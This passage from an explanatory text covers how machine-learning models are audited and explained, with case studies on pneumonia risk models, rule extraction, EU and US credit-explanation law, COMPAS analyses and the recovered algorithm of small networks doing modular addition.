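- If the systolic blood pressure is below 60, predict high risk.

Each rule had a strength based on how well it performed on the training patients. When rules disagreed about a patient, the program added up the strengths on each side and chose the side with the larger sum. If no rule applied, it predicted high risk. Another person can carry out this procedure by hand, but it would be tedious because the rule sets in the 1997 comparison had between 90 and 427 rules.

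The doctors on the project wanted a death rate of at most about 1% among patients marked low risk. Ambrosino and colleagues therefore penalized the program more for marking a patient low risk who then died than for the opposite mistake. With equal penalties, the program classified 90% of the test patients correctly, but it marked nearly everyone low risk, and almost 10% of those patients died. When the penalty for the first mistake was 30 times as large as for the second, the program marked 35% of the patients low risk, and 1% of them died. This met the doctors' target, but the program classified only 45% of patients correctly because it recommended hospital for so many who survived.

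According to Caruana and colleagues, the program also learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Neither 1990s paper includes this rule, so the claim depends on what Caruana and colleagues wrote two decades later.

In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), Caruana recalls that when the team asked its doctors about the rule, they thought it was probably a true pattern. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk for someone with pneumonia, so they had probably admitted these patients at once, often to intensive care. People with asthma may also notice breathing trouble sooner and seek help earlier. The treatment worked so well that asthmatic patients died less often than other pneumonia patients.

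The rule was dangerous because the model was supposed to help decide who got that treatment. Of all pneumonia patients, 11% die in hospital. To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose that 5% of asthmatic patients die in hospital with intensive care and 25% would die at home. Hospital records could provide the 5% figure but not the 25% figure, because they include no asthmatic patients who stayed at home. A model trained on those records would correctly learn that asthma goes with a lower death rate, and a doctor who used it to choose patients for home treatment would send the asthmatics home.

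Cooper and colleagues had stated that this use of the data assumes that a patient who is very unlikely to die in hospital is also very unlikely to die at home. They knew the assumption needed checking. The ideal test would assign patients to hospital or home at random, but that would be unethical because some severely ill patients would be sent home.

Ordinary testing would not have exposed the problem, because the test patients came from the same hospitals and had received the same care. A model that gave asthmatics a lower risk would score better on them. Whether the pattern is an error depends on how the model is used. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting deaths under current treatment should keep it.

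### What the team did with the neural network

The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the pattern too. They could have tested this by entering the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without, and comparing the predicted risks. They also knew several ways to repair the network, such as retraining it without the asthmatic patients. Caruana and colleagues explain that the asthma problem alone did not rule the network out. They were more worried about patterns they had not thought to test for. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive especially intensive care, and the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

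The project used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but the pattern was a single negative weight, which the researchers could set to zero or make positive.

### An additive model of the same patients

Caruana and his co-authors returned to the 14,199 patients with a newer kind of model, a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions. It has the form

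$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability of death and $\beta_0$ is a baseline. Each $f_j$ is a curve that gives the number of points a finding adds or subtracts. The last sum covers selected pairs of findings, such as age and cancer. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs. The pneumonia model had 56 terms, 46 for single findings and 10 for pairs, and a doctor can look at a graph of each one.

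The baseline is about −2.2 points, which corresponds to a 10% risk. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, so if no other feature contributes, the total is −1.85, or a risk of 13.6%. If asthma contributes −0.3, a value chosen here for illustration, the risk for an 86-year-old with asthma is 10.4%. Setting the asthma term to zero returns the risk to 13.6%, and setting it to +0.3 raises it to 17.5%. The description of the model is the model itself, so an edit always has the effect that the graph shows. But the doctor has to use medical knowledge to choose the new value, because it can't be determined from the hospital records.

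Removing asthma from the data before training can shift part of its effect onto related findings, such as wheezing, which makes the pattern harder to see. Caruana therefore advises keeping such variables in the data and editing the model after training, for example by setting the asthma term to zero.

The graphs also revealed patterns that the rules from the 1990s had not, although both models were trained on the same hospital records. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, perhaps for the same reason as asthma. Caruana's slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022) also list heart disease and obstructed airways.

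Another graph showed that the records gave a heart rate of 0 for 91% of the patients, meaning that the rate was either normal or not written down. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, so the model had no data for learning the risk in that range.

The additive model had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a method that combines many decision trees. The 2015 table does not include a neural network, but Caruana later wrote that the additive model matched the best networks from the 1990s.

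### Ways to extract rules from a network

The additive model describes the patients in a readable form, but it does not reveal what the old neural network had learned. Someone auditing an existing network needs a description of that network, which rule extraction tries to supply as a list of if-then rules. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers on the subject, the earliest from 1988. Researchers classify the methods by how much they use the network's internals.

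Decompositional methods write a rule for each neuron in the network. For example, suppose a neuron has three yes-or-no inputs with weights 3, 2 and 2, and is active when the weights of its true inputs add up to more than 3.5. No single input is enough, but any two are, so the neuron's rule is "be active if at least two of the three inputs are true". Once every neuron has a rule, the method substitutes the rules of earlier neurons into those of later ones until only the network's original inputs are left.

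The computation needed to find such rules grows quickly with the number of inputs. If all 46 pneumonia findings were yes-or-no questions, a neuron connected to all of them would have about 70 trillion possible input combinations, so programs use shortcuts to avoid checking them all. Many of these methods also treat a neuron as either on or off, which loses information when its activation can take values in between.

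Pedagogical methods give the network inputs, record its answers and learn rules that reproduce those answers. They don't examine the network's internals, so they work with any model that can be queried, including one whose owner keeps the weights secret.

Eclectic methods combine the two. Al Iqbal (2011) proposes one called HERETIC in *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks*. It records every neuron's inputs and outputs and trains a small decision tree to imitate each neuron. It then substitutes the trees' rules into one another and simplifies the combined rule with a standard logic program. Al Iqbal concedes that before the simplification the combined rule would be as hard to understand as the network.

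### How TREPAN grows a tree

TREPAN is a well-known pedagogical method. In *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (1994), Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik, computer scientists at the University of Wisconsin, argued that rule extraction is a learning problem in which the network can label any number of examples for the learner. They used this idea in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995) to develop TREPAN, which builds a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a verdict.

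In an invented example, TREPAN first runs the data of 100 pneumonia patients through the network, which classifies 40 as high risk and 60 as low risk. TREPAN does not use the patients' actual outcomes, because the tree is supposed to imitate the network.

The program then looks for the question that best separates the two groups of answers. It measures the uncertainty in a group by its entropy,

$$H(q)=-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

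where $q$ is the share of patients the network calls high risk. Entropy is 0 when the network gives the same answer for everybody and 1 when its answers are evenly split. For all 100 patients it is 0.97. Suppose that 50 of them breathe fast and the network calls 35 of these high risk, but only 5 of the other 50. The entropies of the two halves are 0.88 and 0.47, which average 0.68. Asking about fast breathing therefore removes 0.29 of the uncertainty. If the network calls 21 of 50 men and 19 of 50 women high risk, asking about sex removes almost none. TREPAN chooses breathing. (It can also ask compound questions, such as whether at least two of three findings are present.)

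If the tree stopped at these two branches, it would classify every patient with fast breathing as high risk and everyone else as low risk. It would agree with the network on 70% of the first group and 90% of the second. To decide which branch to extend, TREPAN multiplies the share of patients who reach a branch by the share of those patients on whom the tree and the network disagree. That gives 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for fast breathing and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for the rest, so TREPAN extends the fast-breathing branch next.

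After several questions, a branch may contain only a handful of real patients. TREPAN then makes up more patients who fit the branch, matching the frequencies in the training data, and runs the network on them. Some of these patients may have combinations of features that never occur in a hospital. TREPAN keeps adding questions until the network gives nearly all patients in each branch the same answer or the tree reaches a size limit.

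Al Iqbal reports the objection that it is unclear why anyone should train a tree on the answers of a network that is not fully accurate, when training it directly on the patient data would skip a stage. This is reasonable if the aim is to predict deaths. But an auditor needs to know about the network's mistakes, and a tree trained on the patient data would not reproduce them.

### What 95% fidelity can leave out

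Craven and Shavlik report that TREPAN's trees had high fidelity to their networks, meaning that a tree and its network gave the same answer on a large share of inputs. Fidelity differs from accuracy, which compares the answers with what happened.

Suppose a hospital's network marks every asthmatic patient low risk, and an auditor extracts rules from its answers that cover age, breathing and blood pressure but never mention asthma. The auditor tests the rules on 1,000 new patients, 40 of whom have asthma. The rules also mark ten of the asthmatics low risk, because they are young and have mild symptoms, but mark the other 30 high risk.

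| Patients | Number | Rules and network agree | They disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Without asthma | 960 | 940 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |

The fidelity is 95%. The network sends all 30 severely ill asthmatics home, but a doctor who read the rules would find them sensible and conclude that it sends these patients to hospital. The auditor could raise the fidelity to 97% by making the rules match the network on every patient without asthma, and the rules would still leave out the dangerous one.

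TREPAN's way of choosing branches offers limited protection. If the 30 disagreements are spread evenly over ten branches, each branch has a priority of 0.003, compared with 0.15 for fast breathing in the earlier example. The tree may reach its size limit before TREPAN splits those branches.

Fidelity for asthmatics alone is 10 out of 40, or 25%, and an auditor who calculated it would see the problem at once. Reporting fidelity separately for each group of patients is therefore an easy improvement. But it works only for groups the auditor thinks to check, and the Pittsburgh team had the same difficulty with its neural network.

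### Same answers, different procedure

A readable model trained to imitate another model's outputs is called a surrogate. Even a surrogate with very high fidelity may reach its answers differently from the original. Suppose nearly all asthmatic patients at some hospital wheeze and hardly anyone else does. The network predicts lower risk for patients who wheeze, while the surrogate has the rule "if the patient has asthma, predict low risk". The two agree on almost every patient. The hospital reads the rule and tries to fix the network by always entering "no asthma". The network's answers don't change, because they don't depend on that input.

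This surrogate does well on the prediction test but fails the intervention test. An auditor could expose the mistake with more queries, for example by inventing a patient who has asthma but doesn't wheeze. Agreement on every possible input would rule out this kind of mistake, but it would not show that the surrogate and the network take the same steps. The two toy networks that find the larger of two numbers can be distinguished only by ablation, which requires switching off neurons, something a purely pedagogical method cannot do.

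The opposite approach, extracting rules from a network's neurons, has not scaled well. El Mekkaoui and colleagues found that most extraction methods suited networks with few layers, though researchers were developing newer ones for deep networks.

Researchers can now also give a language model a sample of inputs with the network's answers and ask it to write rules in English that explain the pattern. It can propose many rules quickly, and their conditions need not correspond to single columns in a table. But the rules can be too vague to pass the naming test, as in "if the patient seems frail, predict high risk." The language model has also been trained on a great deal of medical text that describes asthma as a danger to pneumonia patients, so it may write the rule a sensible doctor would follow and miss the strange one that the network uses. Like TREPAN's trees, its rules need to be compared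 with the network's answers on new patients.

### Building a readable model in the first place

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining closed models for high-stakes decisions and build readable ones instead. An explanation that agreed with the model in every case, she reasoned, could replace the model. One that agrees in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a user can't tell which cases those are. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending.

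Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models have to be less accurate. She says that when the data consist of meaningful columns, such as age and blood pressure, careful work usually produces a readable model that does about as well as a closed one. The additive pneumonia model supports her claim, since it did slightly better than random forests on the same patients.

Critics reply that readable models are less accurate on some tasks, and that this can harm people too. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, compared eleven models on a second set of 2,287 patients, some of whom had been treated at home. The models had to predict death within 30 days, admission to intensive care for certain emergencies, or another severe complication. The best was a neural network that learned to rank patients by risk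 while also predicting related facts, such as length of hospital stay. Hospital care cost 18 to 28 times as much as care at home, and Cooper and colleagues concluded that even small improvements in prediction were worth having because the disease is so common.

Caruana and colleagues report an AUC of 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression, evidently on this second set of patients. The difference is large, and a hospital that chose logistic regression for its readability would have had worse predictions. However, logistic regression is a poor example of a readable model, because it can only fit straight lines unless someone adds other terms by hand. Rudin's case is harder to make for photographs or free text, where a single pixel or word means little by itself.

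A readable model can also have too many terms to read in full. Caruana and colleagues trained another additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home. It learned from 195,901 patients with 3,956 findings each, and its AUC of 0.783 was practically equal to that of the best closed model they tried. Instead of going through all 4,456 of its terms, they explained its predictions for three patients, using the six terms that added most to each patient's risk. One patient had been admitted 19 times in the past year, which largely explained a predicted risk of 93%. A doctor can check an explanation like this in a minute, but it would not reveal a term like the one for asthma, which lowers a patient's risk and so would never appear among the six that raise it most.

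## Credit and recidivism scores: what outside auditors may demand and can rebuild

The Pittsburgh researchers could examine their models freely because they had built them. People who are refused credit or rated as likely to reoffend by a company's software usually see only the result. EU law gives some of them a right to an explanation. In the United States, journalists and researchers have used public records to try to work out how COMPAS, a recidivism score with a secret formula, rates defendants.

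### A phone contract for ten euros a month

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. When CK tried to find out why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". Yet the information it sent her, including a score, indicated that her credit standing was very good.

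An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company owed CK a better explanation. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough, although it had told her nothing more since. CK went to court again, and this time the court appointed an expert to say what the company had to disclose. The expert listed:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
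- the mathematical formula for the score
- the value CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. With all this, CK could have recalculated her own score and checked the formula against other people's. The formula would meet the naming test used for the other cases here, and the list would allow a prediction test.

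The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union for guidance. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles CK to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The company must explain which of her data it used and how, in a way she can understand, even if the calculation is complicated.

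However, the Court held that a company cannot meet this duty merely by handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. So the formula at the centre of the expert's list would not be enough by itself. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result.

### What such an explanation has to get right

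An invented scorecard shows how much this leaves open. A lender adds up points for three factors and accepts anyone with at least 50.

| Factor | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at address | under 2 years: 5 | 2 to 5 years: 15 | over 5 years: 25 |
| Time in job | under 2 years: 10 | 2 to 5 years: 20 | over 5 years: 30 |
| Missed payments last year | two or more: 0 | one: 20 | none: 30 |

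An applicant has spent one year at her address and one year in her job, and has missed one payment. She gets 5 + 10 + 20 = 35 points, so the lender refuses her. The lender tells her, "If you had lived at your address for more than five years, we would have accepted you." This is true, because she would have had 55 points. More than five years in her job would also have got her accepted. With a clean payment record, she would still have been refused, because she would have had only 45 points.

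The lender's sentence states a condition and a result, so it passes the naming test for this applicant. But it covers very little of the scorecard, and many other scorecards would also make it true. Two honest employees could also give her different explanations, one about her address and one about her job. The ruling does not require their explanations to agree or to cover anyone else's score.

The ruling does require a form of the prediction test, since the explanation has to describe the procedure "actually applied". The account that CK received fails this test in her own case, because a reader of it would have expected the operator to accept her. If the Vienna court confirms the discrepancy, the company has to explain how the real assessment reached a different result.

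Changing the applicant's data resembles the intervention test, but it is weaker because it alters only the input, not the system. The difference hardly matters for a scorecard, because each factor has its own row. A lender that used a neural network, however, could offer only rules from a surrogate model, and even if those rules closely matched the network's outputs, that would not prove that the network had applied them.

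### Who may see a secret formula

The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must receive enough information to check the company's explanation herself. It worried that a company could otherwise send people false explanations without risk. Dun & Bradstreet said its method was a trade secret.

Under the ruling, a company that makes this claim must give the protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much she may see. Austrian law generally denied people access when it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

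This lets someone outside the company check the explanation, which matters more than whether CK personally sees the formula. But if the judge keeps the formula confidential, other examiners cannot repeat the check. CK would then have to trust the judge and any expert the judge consults, and the check would not be an audit as defined here.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law is narrower. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles an applicant to the specific principal reasons for a refusal. The lender can't just tell her that she failed to reach a qualifying score. According to the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. If the refusal is based on a scoring system, the reasons must come from the factors that system scores. The lender need not explain how or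 why a factor counted against her, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that she had lived there too briefly.

The commentary accepts more than one way of choosing the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who just passed, or with the average for all applicants, and select the factors on which she fell furthest below. With made-up averages for the scorecard above, the two methods disagree:

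| | Address | Job | Payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 5 | 10 | 20 | 35 |
| Average of those who just passed | 18 | 14 | 20 | 52 |
| Average of all applicants | 14 | 26 | 24 | 64 |

Compared with people who barely passed, she is 13 points short on address and 4 short on job. Compared with all applicants, she is 9 short on address and 16 short on job. Using the same scorecard, a lender that gave only its top reason would cite her address under the first method and her job under the second. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but says that giving more than four is unlikely to help.

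Such a notice can help an applicant find a mistake in her file, but she would need the points, the bands and the pass mark to recalculate her score.

### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk page *Article 86* gives the text as of 27 July 2026. The article covers most of the uses listed as high-risk in the Act's Annex III. Leaseurope, a leasing trade association, notes that these include evaluating people's creditworthiness. Someone who believes a significant decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

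The right CK invoked covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of a system's output, so it would still apply if a loan officer signed off on the decision. In other respects it is weaker. It does not mention the procedure actually applied, and it does not apply where another EU law already provides the right. The duty to explain falls on the organisation that used the system, which may have bought the score from another company without learning how it works.

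BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the Dun & Bradstreet ruling should guide the reading of Article 86, since both laws refer to "meaningful" information and serve similar purposes. It wants explanations detailed enough to show a consumer whether somebody has broken the law, for instance by using biased data or failing to supervise the system. This would require far more than a list of the main elements. BEUC has asked the EU for guidelines, which suggests it doesn't expect companies to adopt this reading unprompted.

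It is also unclear whom the article binds in late 2026. A manual from Austria's Sozialministerium (2025) gave its starting date as 2 August 2026, when the Act generally began to apply. The EU then amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus. The final text from the Council of the European Union (2026) does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, but it postpones until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify systems as high-risk for the uses in Annex III.

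The amended Act also exempts operators of systems that were in use or on the market before that date, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Read literally, these provisions mean that applicants have little prospect of enforcing Article 86 against a private lender before December 2027. A lender that keeps its old scorecard unchanged might remain exempt after that. CK's right under the GDPR does not depend on these dates.

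### ProPublica's records from Broward County

COMPAS rates a defendant's risk of reoffending on a scale from 1 to 10. Its developer, Northpointe, which later became part of Equivant, did not publish the full formula. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence of Eric Loomis, who had argued that he could not challenge a COMPAS score used at his sentencing because the company kept its method secret. The court required future reports to warn judges about the secrecy, but it did not order an examination of the formula, as an Austrian judge now can for a credit score.

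For *Machine Bias* (2016), ProPublica journalists Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson and colleagues obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and used court records to find out who was charged with another crime within two years. Their main analysis covered more than 7,000 people. Among those who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

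Both claims concern the scores and what happened later, so both can be true without revealing how COMPAS calculates them. ProPublica came closer to describing the procedure when it fitted a logistic regression to the scores. It found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score, after allowing for age, sex, criminal record and later offences.

### The age curve

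Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker objected in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020) that this result depended on a wrong assumption about age. ProPublica's regression put defendants into three age bands, the youngest covering everyone under 25. If a score falls steeply with age within a band, such a regression can attribute part of the effect of age to race.

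Suppose a score uses only age, giving 4 points to people aged 20 and 2 points to people aged 24. Among defendants under 25, three quarters of one racial group are 20 and the rest are 24, while in another group the proportions are reversed. The first group averages 3.5 points and the second 2.5. An analyst who knows each defendant's race, but not their exact age beyond its being under 25, would see a one-point gap and might attribute it to race. In Broward County, Black defendants were younger on average than white defendants.

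Northpointe had published the general form of its score for violent reoffending:

$$\text{score}=-w_1\,\text{age}-w_2\,\text{age at first arrest}+w_3\,\text{violence}+w_4\,\text{education and work}+w_5\,\text{noncompliance}$$

The last three terms are scales built from a person's record and questionnaire answers. The company did not publish the weights, so outsiders cannot calculate a score from the formula. But they can test one of its predictions, that the score falls in a straight line with age.

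To test this, Rudin and her co-authors plotted each person's raw score, the total before conversion to the 1-to-10 scale, against age. The lowest scores at each age should belong to people for whom the other terms add almost nothing, so the lower edge of the plot should show the contribution of age. That edge fell steeply for young adults and then flattened, which contradicts the published form.

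They then subtracted the curve from each person's score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without information about race. Including race made little difference. They concluded that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history. They were cautious because they lacked many of the questionnaire answers and could reconstruct only part of the score. Their conclusion doesn't refute ProPublica's error figures, which are the same whichever formula produced the scores.

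### Equal accuracy with different verdicts

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that a model with only two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), they trained the model on the Broward County data. Its predictions were correct for about 67% of defendants, compared with about 65% for COMPAS.

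Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, obtained similar accuracy with a list that fits on a card:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict another arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict another arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict another arrest.
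4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list passes the naming test, and a clerk could apply it without a computer. It is a strong argument against paying for a secret score. But matching a score's accuracy does not recover its procedure. Both simple models learned from what defendants later did, not from the scores COMPAS gave those defendants, so they were not trained to reproduce its mistakes.

Two models can be almost equally accurate and still disagree about many people. If one is right 66.8% of the time and the other 65.4%, and they never make a mistake about the same person, they agree on only 32.2% of people. Real models agree more often than that. Dressel and Farid also asked volunteers recruited online to judge 1,000 of the defendants from short descriptions. The majority verdict was right for 670 people, and COMPAS for 652. The two gave the same verdict on 692 people, so using the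 volunteers' verdicts to predict those of COMPAS would have given the wrong answer for the other 308.

To describe COMPAS itself, researchers would have to fit a model to its scores and measure how closely the model reproduces them. They might still choose the wrong inputs. Equivant stated in its reply to Dressel and Farid that the risk assessment had only six inputs, though many outsiders had assumed that COMPAS used all 137 items on its questionnaire.

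### What each examiner could see

COMPAS is partly hand-built and partly learned. Its developers chose the questions and the form of the formula, then set the weights using data on past offenders. For many credit scorecards, people likewise choose the factors and a regression fits the points. If Dun & Bradstreet really gave its factors equal weight, a person chose those weights rather than deriving them from data. All these systems would fit on a page or two, so secrecy is the main obstacle to describing them.

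Outside examiners can have several kinds of access. Documents give the owner's account of the system. A file of past scores shows how it scored real people. Queries let an examiner enter invented cases and see the results. With the formula and its weights, anyone can recalculate a score.

| Examiner | Scores or queries | Documents | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CK | her own score | the company's brief account | no |
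| The expert in Vienna, if the company complied | a year of past scores | factors and intervals | yes |
| A refused applicant in the US | none required | principal reasons | no |
| ProPublica | thousands of past scores | public material | no |
| Rudin, Wang and Coker | the same past scores | the published form of the formula | no |
| The Pittsburgh team, with its own models | unlimited queries | everything | yes |

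EU law now gives the European Commission's AI Office much wider access. Under the amendments published by the Council of the European Union, the office can order companies to provide access to their AI systems and explain them, and it can appoint independent auditors. These powers mainly cover systems built on a general-purpose model by the company or group that developed the model, and systems on very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities would oversee an ordinary credit scorecard.

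An examiner could have settled the dispute about age with queries alone, by entering one invented defendant at every age from 18 to 70, keeping all the other answers the same, and plotting the scores. Rudin and her co-authors had to infer that curve from the lowest scores of thousands of different people.

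## Modular addition: small networks whose algorithm has been recovered

The outsiders who examined COMPAS could not see its weights or enter their own cases. Researchers who train a small network can do both, and if the task is simple enough, they can run the network on every possible input. Since 2023, several teams have done this with networks that learn a kind of arithmetic called modular addition, and they have recovered exact procedures. But different networks used different procedures for the same sums, and two teams that studied a related task disagreed about what the same kind of network does.

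Modular addition wraps around, like the hours on a clock. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In general, *a* + *b* modulo *p* is the remainder when *a* + *b* is divided by *p*.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained networks to add modulo 113. Their main network was a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models. Attention, which combines information from different input positions in proportions that depend on the input, passed the two numbers to a single layer of 512 neurons. The network received the numbers from 0 to 112 as 113 unrelated symbols, so nothing in the input showed that 6 comes after 5. The team trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

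### Adding numbers by adding angles

The procedure that Nanda and colleagues recovered has four steps:

1. Place both numbers on a circle. The number *a* becomes the point with coordinates cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/*p*. The whole number *k* is the frequency, which fixes how many times the numbers from 0 to *p* − 1 wind round the circle.
2. Add the two angles, using the trigonometric identities

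$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b))=\sin(wa)\cos(wb)+\cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

3. Give every candidate answer *c* the score

$$\cos(w(a+b-c))=\cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc)+\sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

4. Do the same for a few other frequencies, add up each candidate's scores and choose the candidate with the highest total.

With a modulus of 7, the sum 5 + 4 is short enough to work through. For *k* = 1, each number is 51.4 degrees further round the circle than the one before. The number 5 is at (−0.22, −0.97) and the number 4 at (−0.90, −0.43). The identities give

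$$\cos(w(a+b))=(-0.22)(-0.90)-(-0.97)(-0.43)=-0.22$$

and, in the same way, 0.97 for the sine. The point (−0.22, 0.97) is where the number 2 stands, and 2 is the right answer, since 9 leaves a remainder of 2. The table gives the scores for this frequency and for *k* = 2.

| Candidate *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for *k* = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
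| Score for *k* = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the correct answer, 2, already scores highest, but only by 0.38. With both frequencies, its lead grows to 1.60 because the waves add up at 2 and partly cancel elsewhere. The larger lead makes small errors in the network's arithmetic less likely to change the result.

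The procedure is an algorithm in the sense used here, because it gives the right answer for every pair of inputs. It also passes the naming test, since anyone with a calculator can carry it out.

### Evidence from the weights and from ablation

We have to identify this network's procedure from its internal parts and the scores it gives to all 113 candidate answers. As with the toy networks that find the larger of two numbers, comparing final answers cannot show which procedure the network uses.

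Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves of different frequencies. This modulus has 56 possible frequencies. The table that converts symbols into activations contained significant amounts of only six, and the rest of the network used five of these: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency accounted for most of the variation in 433 of the 512 neurons. A sum of five cosines, one for each frequency the network used, reproduced 95% of the variation in its scores.

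The team then removed frequencies from the scores and measured the effect on the loss, a penalty that falls as the network gives the right answer a higher probability. Removing any of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably, while removing any other did not raise it. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the part of the scores that the description leaves out was slightly harming the network's performance.

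In another experiment, they removed the ten combinations of neuron activations that carry the sines and cosines of the five frequencies. The loss rose from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

### From memorising to computing

The network did not use this procedure from the start. It soon got all the training pairs right but kept failing on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on those other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a delayed jump grokking.

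To see what happened before the jump, Nanda and colleagues calculated two more losses from saved copies of the network. For the restricted loss, they kept only the five frequencies in the scores. For the excluded loss, they removed those five and tested the network on its training pairs.

During the first 1,400 passes, the excluded loss fell along with the ordinary training loss. The network was memorising answers, which it could do without the five frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, although the ordinary losses hardly changed. The network was coming to rely on the circles even for pairs it had memorised. The test results improved suddenly only in the third phase, up to about pass 14,000, when weight decay removed the memorised answers. (Weight decay is a part of the learning rule that constantly shrinks all weights,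 so that only useful ones stay large.)

An examiner who stopped training at pass 5,000 would therefore have found two procedures in one network. Nobody can calculate the restricted and excluded losses without knowing which five frequencies the finished network will use. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes grokking as the most complete demonstration of such measures, but notes that researchers typically derive them from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier copies of the network. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come.

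The choice of frequencies depends largely on chance. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), which analyses two-layer networks, the frequencies compete within each neuron during training. The winner depends on how strong each one was in the random starting weights and how well its phases, the positions of its waves, were aligned. Two networks can therefore follow the same procedure with different values of *k*, which a second team would have to read off from each network. (Language models also represent numbers partly with waves like these.)

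### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that a small change in design leads to a different procedure. They trained two kinds of transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention and used the procedure above, which they call the clock. The other, whose attention always combined the two inputs in the same fixed proportions, used a procedure they call the pizza. Both networks placed the numbers on circles and got every sum right.

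The clock has to multiply coordinates of the two points, which attention makes possible. The pizza uses their midpoint instead. The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre of the circle. The lines for the different answers divide the disc into slices, and the network has to identify which slice contains the midpoint.

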